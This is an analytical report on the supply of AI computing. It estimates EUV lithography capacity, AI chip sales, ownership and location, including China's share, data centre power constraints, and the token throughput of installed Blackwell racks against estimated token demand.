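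Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, argued in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that logic was already scarce. He said that AI companies had taken over capacity from phones and PCs, but that there was no more to take. When Google asked for more chips, he said, TSMC offered perhaps 5% to 10% extra for 2026.

This seems hard to reconcile with AI using only about a tenth of advanced logic in 2025. Part of the explanation is that Epoch AI's figure combines 3 nm with 5 nm, while the new AI chips all compete for 3 nm, where Apple used more wafers in 2025 than the four AI designers combined. Long contracts also stop designers from outbidding other customers straight away. The 10% or 12% figure is sound for 2025, but it doesn't mean that AI designers can still get more 3 nm wafers whenever they are willing to pay.

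### How many wafers can an EUV machine process?

If logic and memory makers both need to expand, they need more lithography machines. The conversion from machines to wafers is another short formula:

wafers a year = machines × wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × uptime ÷ EUV passes per wafer

Each pass through an EUV machine prints one layer on a wafer. Patel assumes that a machine processes 75 wafers an hour with 90% uptime, and that a 3 nm wafer needs 20 EUV passes. (Most of the wafer's roughly 70 printed layers are made with DUV.) One machine can then make 75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9, or about 591,000 passes a year, enough for nearly 30,000 wafers.

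ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its 2025 annual report, lists sales of 48 EUV machines that year, up from 44 in 2024. At Patel's rates, those 48 machines could make 28 million passes a year, enough for 1.4 million 3 nm wafers if they did nothing else. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world made about that many 3 nm wafers in 2025, so one year's machines could in theory have doubled output. In practice, many of the machines go to memory makers or to newer processes. The number of machines sold also understates the growth in capacity, because ASML speeds up older machines already in its customers' fabs.

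### Testing 3.5 machines per gigawatt

In the same interview, Patel estimated that a gigawatt of AI chips takes about 3.5 EUV machines. By his count, filling a one-gigawatt data centre with Rubin systems takes 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. At 20 EUV passes each, the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million passes, and he estimates about 2 million for all the wafers together. Dividing by 591,000 passes per machine gives 3.4, which he rounds up to 3.5.

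The 3.5 machines make a gigawatt's worth of chips each year they run, so a fleet of 35 working only on AI would support 10 new gigawatts a year.

The total of 2 million passes is consistent with the wafer numbers. Chen (2026) reports in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* that SK Hynix prints four or five layers of its recent DRAM with EUV, so the memory needs 680,000 to 850,000 passes. The 5 nm wafers add at most 120,000, even if each needs as many passes as a 3 nm wafer. The total is therefore between about 1.8 and 2.1 million.

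The speed of the machines matters much more. Patel's 75 wafers an hour is about a third of the 220 that ASML advertises for a recent model, and Chen argues that the real speed is even lower.

| Wafers an hour | Uptime | Passes per machine each year | Machines per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 (advertised) | 90% | 1,734,000 | 1.2 |
| 75 (Patel) | 90% | 591,000 | 3.4 |
| 50 (Chen's upper limit) | 80% | 350,000 | 5.7 |

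Chen starts from a March 2026 Korean filing in which SK Hynix disclosed an order for about $8 billion of EUV machines. Chen takes this to mean 40 machines, and assumes that half will serve an expansion of 100,000 wafers a month with five EUV layers each. Those 20 machines would then handle 500,000 passes a month, or 25,000 each, which is only 43 wafers an hour at 80% uptime. If the machines were much faster, SK Hynix would not have needed so many. One possible reason for the low speed is that fabs expose each wafer to more light than the advertised speed assumes, which takes longer.

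The weakest assumption is the number of machines. Tom's Hardware puts ASML's 2025 revenue from EUV machines at €11.6 billion ($13.8 billion), an average of about $288 million for each of the 48. At that price, $8 billion buys 28 machines, not 40. Half of the 28 would have to process 62 wafers an hour each, which is much closer to Patel's figure, and a gigawatt would take 4.6 machines. SK Hynix may also have ordered early for later expansions, in which case its order is weak evidence of the machines' speed. Patel's 75 is plausible but probably a little high.

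The least certain input is the 55,000 wafers, because Patel doesn't show how he got that number. At 20 finished GPUs per wafer, as in the invented example above, 55,000 wafers would make 1.1 million GPUs. A gigawatt would give each GPU about 900 watts, including cooling and networking, but a single Nvidia Blackwell GPU can draw more than 1,000 watts by itself. Some of the wafers must be for other parts, since Rubin systems also use 3 nm for their central processors and network chips. If those parts don't account for the difference, the wafer estimate is too high and a gigawatt takes fewer machines. The error about speed would have the opposite effect, so 3.5 machines is a reasonable central guess, but the true number could easily be 2 or 6.

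Patel then estimated that fabs already had 250 to 300 EUV machines and would have about 700 by 2030, with ASML making 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 700 machines could support at most 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year, if phones and PCs got none. The interview gives the 2030 goal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a gigawatt a week, which would take 182 machines, or about a quarter of the fleet.

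ASML has since expanded its plans. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 in 2026, planned to add 30% for 2027, and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Those increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 104 to 110 in 2028, reaching Patel's figure for the end of the decade about two years early. If production then stayed level, fabs would have 710 to 780 machines by 2030, enough for 203 to 223 gigawatts a year at his ratio. This raises the ceiling only slightly, because most of the fleet consists of machines that ASML has already delivered or that Patel had already counted. Uncertainty about machine speed has a much larger effect, since at 5.7 machines per gigawatt the same fleet would support only 125 to 137 gigawatts a year.

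ASML warned of a shortfall in October alongside record quarterly sales of €11.7 billion, Evertiq reported, so the company may yet expand beyond the July plan. Patel does not expect EUV to become the main limit on AI chips until 2028 or 2029. Before then, the shortage of fabs may matter more, since a fab takes two to three years to build and EUV machines cannot operate without one.

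## How many AI chips exist, who uses them and where are they?

The number of AI chips that a company or country "has" can mean how many it bought, owns now, uses or has inside its borders. These numbers can be very different. For example, Google owns more AI computing capacity than any other company but rents much of it out, while Anthropic is one of the largest users and owns almost none. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers only ownership. Epoch AI estimates sales, use and location separately, from different evidence.

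### Chips sold

The other estimates mostly build on sales, and the basic formula for sales is simple:

chips sold = revenue from a chip ÷ its average price

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter but doesn't consistently split it by chip. Epoch AI splits it using Nvidia's earnings commentary, then divides each chip's revenue by prices from analysts and the press to estimate how many were sold.

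Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave figures in late 2025 that allow a check. He said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. By Epoch AI's split, Hopper revenue was about $126 billion, which at $25,000 each would mean 5 million chips. Epoch AI uses higher prices in most years and gets 4.3 million. This is close to Huang's number, but Epoch AI had raised its prices partly because of what Huang said, so the match is weak evidence. For the newer Blackwell chips, Epoch AI gets 2.54 million and Huang's figure is 3 million. (Huang actually said 6 million, counting the two dies in each chip separately.)

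Other designers disclose less. Epoch AI estimates Google's TPU purchases from Broadcom's revenue and the cost of making the chips, and relies on outside analysts for Huawei. Its revisions give some idea of how large the errors can be. According to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of the number of Google's TPUs by only 5% but of their computing capacity by 36%, mainly because it decided that Google had moved to newer models faster than it had assumed. Most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5-fold in either direction from the median.

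In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI now estimates about 20 million for the end of 2025, including about 4 million from the last quarter, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The total sold by all companies tripled during 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so about 13 million were sold that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold again in 2026, they would add about 33 million, and the total would pass 50 million by the end of the year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, a tenth of the total at the end of 2025.

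Not all of these chips are running. Nvidia often records a sale when it delivers chips to a server maker, which still has to build the server and ship it to a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if these steps take one quarter, or 12 million if they take two. The totals also include chips that owners have since retired, but this matters less because most of the capacity is recent.

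### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

The H100-equivalent compares chips only by peak 8-bit speed, so it doesn't account for memory. The H200 has far more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so each counts as one H100-equivalent. The measure also leaves out software, which affects how much of the peak speed a customer can use. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training models, because training usually depends more on calculation speed than on how fast data moves in and out of memory.

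A count in H100-equivalents can greatly understate growth in inference capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in one year, while capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold. Agentic inference capacity per H100-equivalent therefore rose by about 77%.

The unit also affects comparisons between countries. Huawei's chips have a respectable rated speed, but Epoch AI warns that they may perform differently in practice.

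### Chips owned

No public register lists the owners of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates who owns Nvidia's chips, starting from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers, the American hyperscalers, account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among them using estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, then checks the result against each company's capital spending.

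Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Epoch AI raised the share to about 13% for 2025, because an unchanged share would have meant that a smaller fraction of Meta's capital spending went to Nvidia than in 2024, which is hard to believe of a company that was spending heavily on AI.

Epoch AI also counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about 5 million H100-equivalents to Google, a quarter of the world total. Google's own TPUs account for almost 4 million of these (range 3.1 to 4.5 million).

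The 71% may be slightly too low. Epoch AI published it on 14 April 2026 and corrected an error in its data the next day. According to the *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data, Epoch AI had counted about a million of Oracle's H100-equivalents twice, once for Oracle and once for "other" owners, which made the world total about 5% too large. If the 71% includes the error, the correct share is about 75%.

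Epoch AI also uses the term "ownership" loosely. It assigns chips to the technology company even when outside investors or a property developer own part of the data centre through a joint venture, as with Meta's planned Hyperion site.

### Chips used

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity, both owned and rented, five American AI labs had for research, training and inference in December 2025. The labs include SpaceXAI, which was formerly xAI and is now part of SpaceX.

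| Lab | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its chips were in two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, that outsiders can observe. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders know roughly how many chips the parent companies own but not how the companies divide them. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. The rest serves DeepMind and internal uses such as choosing which ads to show.

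The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, only 42% of what OpenAI spent. Both can be true if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. The size of one Amazon campus also supports a high figure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the campus, built for Anthropic in Indiana, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere, so a total above a million is plausible.

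It isn't always clear which chips to count. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and OpenAI does not control those chips. Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total, but including them could raise it by up to 25%. The median estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind are close, and an increase of that size would put OpenAI's clearly ahead.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. This is 38% of the world's operating capacity if chips take one quarter to install, and 51% if they take two. Epoch AI concludes that the five labs probably used less than half, which is reasonable, though the share would be close to half if installation is slow. The remaining capacity serves smaller AI developers, cloud customers and older kinds of AI, such as the systems that pick posts for an Instagram feed.

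### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents

OpenAI has not said how many chips it uses, but it has disclosed their electrical power, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures most likely refer to IT power, the maximum draw of the servers and networking, excluding cooling.

Running an H100 also takes electricity for the processors, memory and fans in its server. A server with eight H100s draws 1,275 watts per H100, and Epoch AI adds about 14% for other IT equipment, which brings the total to 1,453 watts. One megawatt of IT power can therefore run 688 H100s (1,000,000 ÷ 1,453). The table repeats the calculation for two other chips. The figures for the GB200, a Blackwell system, are per GPU.

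| Chip | IT power per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per megawatt | Total in 1.9 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 688 | 1.31 million |
| Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 754 | 1.43 million |
| GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,211 | 2.30 million |

The number of H100-equivalents OpenAI had depends on its mix of chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the mix OpenAI added each year matches what Nvidia was selling shortly before. This gives about 148 Hoppers for every 100 Blackwells by the end of 2025. Together these 248 chips draw 424 kilowatts and count as 401 H100-equivalents (148 from the Hoppers and 253 from the Blackwells), or about 945 per megawatt. Multiplying by OpenAI's 1,900 megawatts gives 1.80 million H100-equivalents.

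Epoch AI's median is 1.74 million, 3% lower. Its full model includes some older A100s, which do less work per watt, and allows for errors in each input. The range of 1.25 to 2.19 million mainly reflects two uncertainties. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that OpenAI's power figure includes cooling and other building loads as well as IT power, which would mean fewer chips. It is also unsure how long chips took to install, and a shorter delay would mean that more of OpenAI's 2025 additions were Blackwells.

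A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending and the hourly price of renting chips gives 1.64 million for the end of 2025. The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, with 506,000 based on spending and 384,000 based on power.

Dividing each year's estimate by OpenAI's power gives about 515 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2023, 643 a year later and 917 at the end of 2025. Applying the 2023 ratio to the 1.9 gigawatts would give 980,000 H100-equivalents, which is 44% too few. The ratio rises because chip speed increases faster than power consumption. A GB200 draws 44% more power than an H100 but does 2.5 times as many operations.

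Computing capacity can also grow faster than power at a single site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google campus in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, and projects that it will have 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028. The campus's power would grow by two-thirds, while its computing capacity would more than quadruple.

### What limits new data centres

AI companies need more electricity because they are adding computing capacity faster than chips are becoming more efficient. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, which required three times as much power.

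The AI chips sold worldwide by January 2026 would together draw more than 10 gigawatts at full power. A whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips, so the sites housing them would need more than 20 gigawatts. Drawing 20 gigawatts all year would use about 175 terawatt-hours of electricity, but real consumption is lower because not all chips are installed or running at full capacity. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the power draw of AI computing in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's.

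A site needs a grid connection larger than the power of its IT equipment. Power usage effectiveness is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power, and Epoch AI uses values from 1.1 to 1.7. At those values, 1.9 gigawatts of IT equipment needs between 2.1 and 3.2 gigawatts from the grid.

To get a grid connection, a developer applies to the local utility or grid operator, which studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load and what it would have to build. Other applicants may be ahead in the queue. Queue length is a poor measure of real demand, because a developer can apply in several places for a single project. But the delays are real, as west London showed.

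The site also needs large transformers, which reduce the grid's high voltage to a level the data centre can use. Manufacturers usually build the largest ones to order. Some developers avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own electricity with gas turbines, but few companies make large turbines, and those that do also supply ordinary power stations.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip turns into heat, and newer systems produce more of it in less space. At 1,833 watts of server power per GPU, a rack of 72 GB200s draws 132 kilowatts, as much as 88 1.5-kilowatt household heaters. Air can't easily carry that much heat out of one cabinet, so operators pipe liquid to the chips. An older building may need new plumbing and cooling equipment before it can hold these racks, even if it has enough power.

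Construction takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years at the very large data centers covered in GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's tracking. Many of these sites are planned to reach full capacity within two years.

Much of this work happens at the same time, so the slowest part sets the opening date. Suppose a building takes 20 months, its transformers 30 and its grid connection 48. The site opens after 48 months, and getting the transformers sooner doesn't help. If the developer instead buys turbines that arrive after 36 months, the site opens a year earlier. (These numbers are invented.)

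If data centres were the bottleneck for the whole industry, delivered chips would sit in storage for longer and longer. The limited evidence from 2025 suggests that waits got shorter instead. CoreWeave, a large cloud company, said in May that installation took about three months, and late in the year that it took only weeks. One company's experience can't rule out power shortages elsewhere, and developers may order fewer chips when they know a building will be late.

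### Finding the chips on a map

The most direct way to locate chips is to find the buildings that house them. Epoch AI looks for sites in company announcements, news reports and satellite images, then studies permits and more detailed images. Cooling equipment is especially useful because it sits outdoors and shows up in satellite images. The amount of cooling indicates how much heat a site can remove, and therefore how much power its servers can draw. If the type of chip is known, analysts can then convert that power into a number of chips, as with OpenAI.

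By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. Most are very large, and earlier in the year the dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI capacity. Adding up the sites' capacity by country would therefore favour countries with a few huge, well-documented campuses over countries with many small ones.

Customs records offer wider coverage because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most must cross a border to reach a data centre. In October 2026, Epoch AI used trade records and estimates of domestic production to work out where chips had gone since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the United States has 72% of the computing capacity and China about 10%, including chips China makes itself.

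The American share of new computing capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share is about 18% by number of chips, which is higher than its share of computing capacity because Chinese companies use more of the weaker chips.

The United States has 72% of capacity and the five hyperscalers own 71%, but the two figures are close only by coincidence. The hyperscalers have many data centres abroad, and other companies own a large part of the capacity in the United States.

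### How much does China have?

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI capacity range from about 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI estimates that China owns just over 5%. That was about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to a New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. This figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would bring the total to 1.8 million, or 9% of the world's 20 million, close to the 10% estimate from customs records.

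MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's summary of data from Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, puts China's share at 15%, the United States' at 75% and the European Union's at less than 5%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as a lower bound because it counts only verified systems. Even so, 15% is the highest of these estimates of China's share, possibly because a count of known sites can also miss capacity in other countries, which makes China's share look larger.

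The research firm Bernstein estimated China's AI computing power at 14% of America's in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article in the same newsletter. Epoch AI's figures give the same ratio, with China at 10% of the world total and America at 72%. Roughly one-seventh of the American total is the best available estimate for chips inside China. Analysts could test it by working backwards from the capacity that China's models need. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* presents this approach alongside a count of the chips that China has obtained.

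Much less is known about individual Chinese companies, and Epoch AI groups them together. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that ByteDance has the most computing capacity of China's technology giants because it bought Nvidia chips early and in large numbers and also uses chips from the Chinese designer Cambricon. Huawei expects to ship around 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that they will provide less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia's. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

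### One chip, three countries

Chips can change users without moving. SpaceXAI built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for its own models, and in 2026 agreed to rent its full capacity, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user. The deal covered nearly half the capacity SpaceXAI had in December 2025, so the table of five labs was out of date within months, although the national totals did not change.

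When the user is foreign, national totals depend on whether the analyst counts chips by owner, user or location. Oracle, an American company, rents chips to ByteDance, according to SemiAnalysis, and is greatly expanding its data centres in Malaysia, according to the Taipei Times. If ByteDance rents a chip in one of those Malaysian data centres, the chip belongs to the United States by owner, China by user and Malaysia by location. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad depends on where the user has its headquarters, which neither customs records nor satellite images can show.

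## How many tokens can the installed chips produce?

The number of tokens a chip can produce depends on the size of the model and the length of the requests, so an analyst has to assume values for both to estimate output. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce between 500 million tokens a second for very long requests and 20 billion for short ones.

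Epoch AI assumes that every chip runs Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. This was the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index in May 2026, and analysts know much more about the design of open models than of closed ones. The chips are 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million of the newer GB300s, in racks of 72. Each request produces 1,000 output tokens from an input of 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens.

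The shortest request is slightly longer than the average in a16z's *State of AI*. *State of AI* covers more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. Coding agents typically send about 25,000 tokens, and 128,000 represents a long coding session. Epoch AI also requires that each user receive at least 35 tokens a second.

### Prefill and decode

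A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one in the key-value (KV) cache. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, reading the cache at each step instead of processing the whole text again.

In both stages the chips have to move the model's parameters, or weights, from high-bandwidth memory to their computing units. Kimi has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. A GB200 rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds.

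In prefill, one read of the weights serves thousands of input tokens, and the arithmetic takes much longer than the read, so computing speed is the limit. In decode, one read produces only one new token for each user. The computing units finish early and wait for memory, so memory bandwidth is the limit. Providers reduce the waiting by serving many users at once in a batch, because the whole batch shares each read.

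### The formulas

Epoch AI assumes that each stage takes as long as the slower of its two tasks, computing and moving data:

t = max(t_compute, t_data)

This is a reasonable simplification, since a chip can fetch the weights for one layer of the model while it calculates the previous layer. The computing time for prefill is:

t_compute = L_in × B × (2N / F₄ + A / F₈)

L_in is the number of input tokens in each request, and B is the number of users in the batch. N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, which for Kimi is 32 billion of its trillion. Each of these parameters needs one multiplication and one addition, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. F₄ and F₈ are the rack's speeds in operations per second with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers.

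A is the number of operations per token for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it:

A = 2 × (d_k + d_v) × C × heads × layers

C is the number of tokens of context. d_k and d_v are the lengths of the keys and values, which are lists of numbers. "Heads" is the number of attention calculations in each layer, and "layers" is the number of layers. Because A grows with the context, doubling the input roughly quadruples the attention work for the whole request.

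The time for moving data is:

t_data = (W + K × B) / M

W is the size of the weights in bytes, K is the size of one user's cache in bytes, and M is the memory bandwidth. To calculate K, multiply the number of values stored per token in each layer by the number of layers, the bytes per value and the context length. Prefill moves this data once, but decode moves it again for every output token, so a 1,000-token answer requires moving it 1,000 times during decode.

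Compute time in decode follows the same kind of formula, with output tokens in place of input tokens. Kimi also compresses its cache, which greatly reduces the data to move but makes attention in decode take three to four times as many operations.

### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

A GB200 rack can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). The weights require 64 billion operations per token, or 512 trillion for an input of 8,000 tokens, which take the rack 0.71 milliseconds. Attention brings the total to about 1 millisecond per user. Prefill for a batch of 100 users therefore needs about 100 milliseconds of computing, while moving the data takes only about 0.9 milliseconds for the entire batch.

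To produce the 1,000 output tokens, the rack has to read the weights 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds however many users there are. Reading the caches adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user. Epoch AI puts the computing time for decode at 0.3 milliseconds per user in one place and 0.5 in another, and uses the 0.5 figure in its total.

The rack can do both stages at once. In chunked prefill, the computing units start on the next batch's input while they would otherwise be waiting for memory. The time for a full cycle, in milliseconds, is then the larger of the total computing time and the total data-movement time:

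t_cycle = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

throughput = L_out × B / t_cycle

L_out is the number of output tokens per request. These formulas give the following results for different batch sizes.

| Users in the batch | Computing | Data movement | Output tokens a second, whole rack | Output tokens a second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 400 | 600 ms | 1,069 ms | 374,000 | 935 |
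| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 1,869 ms | 667,000 | 333 |

Adding users to a batch raises the rack's output until the batch reaches 869 users, because more users share each read of the weights. Beyond that, each extra user adds 1.5 milliseconds of computing to the cycle, so total output stays the same and each user gets slower service. Output stops rising sooner with longer inputs, at about 130 users when inputs are 25,000 tokens long.

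Epoch AI also allows for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. Each correct guess saves a read of the weights. This makes decode about three times faster at a given batch size, but it speeds up the whole request by at most a factor of two and doesn't help once compute is the limit. With speculative decoding and a more detailed treatment of attention, Epoch AI gets a theoretical rate of 610,000 to 640,000 tokens a second for the rack.

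### Correcting for real machines

Chips rarely reach their advertised speeds. Epoch AI therefore compared its formulas with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design as K2.6. The runs come from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's collection of inference tests. The formulas fit the runs best with the chips at 65% of their advertised computing speed and 30% of their advertised memory bandwidth, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections reduce the rack's estimated output to 400,000 tokens a second.

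The reduction is close to what the 65% alone would produce, as expected when computing is the limit. But 400,000 is an extrapolation, because even the largest Kimi tests ran on much less than a full rack. The uncorrected formulas also overestimated the test results fivefold on average, though by less at high throughput.

A rack producing 400,000 tokens a second can serve about 11,400 users at once at 35 tokens a second each. Many services are now faster. Chinese models averaged 78 tokens a second in August 2026 and typical foreign models 113, according to a report by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, summarised in 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026). Faster service usually requires smaller batches, which can lower the rack's total output.

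Better software can considerably increase the number of tokens a fleet can produce without adding chips. 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) describes Mooncake, a Chinese system that runs prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. Mooncake handles 75% more requests on the same hardware than a system whose chips alternate between the two stages. Epoch AI already assumes that the stages overlap, so an analyst can't simply add 75% to its estimate.

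### From one rack to the fleet

Epoch AI counts 27,000 GB200 racks, which could produce 10.8 billion tokens a second at 400,000 each. There are also 21,000 GB300 racks, which have 50% more computing speed. If they also produce tokens 50% faster, they add 12.6 billion a second, for a total of about 23 billion. Epoch AI reports 20 billion, apparently after rounding to one significant digit.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of output tokens for the three request lengths, along with the input tokens the chips would have to process at the same time.

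| Tokens per request, input and output | Output tokens a second | Input tokens a second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 160 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 150 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 64 billion | 64.5 billion |

The installed chips produce one-fortieth as many output tokens with the longest requests as with the shortest. The total number of tokens, counting both input and output, falls less than threefold because the chips spend much more of their time processing input when requests are long.

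The 500 million figure is probably too low for coding agents. Epoch AI assumes every request is new, so the chips process all 128,000 tokens from scratch. But an agent sends mostly the same text at each step of a task, so a provider can reuse the cache from the previous step instead of recomputing it.

### How many tokens do people use?

Google processed over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That is about 1.2 billion a second. For the whole world, Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Goldman Sachs's May figure was much lower, at 5.6 quadrillion a month, according to I/O Fund's *AI token demand shattering forecasts*. That is 2.2 billion a second.

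These totals almost certainly include input tokens, while Epoch AI's capacity figures count only output. Converting one to the other requires the ratio of input to output tokens, which Google does not publish. Epoch AI assumes eight input tokens for each output token, which gives Google about 130 million output tokens a second. Thompson (2026), who tracks AI companies' token counts, assumes three to one when a company reports only a total, which would give about 300 million. The ratio for coding agents, 25 to one, would give under 50 million.

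Epoch AI also estimates how many tokens software engineers might use if they all worked like those at the heaviest-using companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 24 million each per day. At 25 input tokens for each output token, that is roughly 1 million output tokens a day. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi. The world has about 30 million software engineers, about 47% of whom use AI daily. If those daily users each used 1 million to 25 million output tokens a day, together they would use between 200 million and 4 billion a second.

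The upper figure is a poor guide to current demand because $300 is a spending limit and most engineers presumably spend less. With input tokens included, that figure would be about 20 times Exponential View's estimate for all AI use in the world. Even if engineers used only as many tokens as the average Meta employee, they alone would account for roughly three-quarters of that estimate. Averages also hide large differences between users. By Thompson's figures, one OpenAI employee used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, the same amount as 850 average Meta employees combined.

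Epoch AI warns that chips would struggle to meet this potential demand if requests were 128,000 tokens long, but it calculated the demand using 25,000-token requests. If Meta's employees used the same total number of tokens in the longer requests, the low estimate would fall from about 160 million output tokens a second (which Epoch AI rounds to 200 million) to about 30 million, far below the capacity of 500 million. The high estimate would still exceed that capacity.

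### Growth has slowed at Google

Epoch AI estimates that token volume is growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and worldwide. Google's own figures show slower growth more recently. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, lists Google's monthly volume as 9.7 trillion tokens in April 2024 and over 480 trillion in April 2025, a fiftyfold increase. Google's *Q3 earnings call* gives 1.3 quadrillion for October 2025. The May 2026 figure of 3.2 quadrillion is 6.7 times the April 2025 figure.

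The latest numbers cover only Google's API, through which other companies' software uses its models. API traffic rose about 4.6-fold in a year, from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). These figures exclude Google's search summaries and chatbot app, so the company's total token volume may have grown at a different rate.

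观察者网's *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026) puts China's token count for June 2026 at 175 trillion a day by the official core measure and 500 trillion by a wider one. The wider count equals 5.8 billion tokens a second, more than Exponential View's estimate for the whole world in the first quarter.

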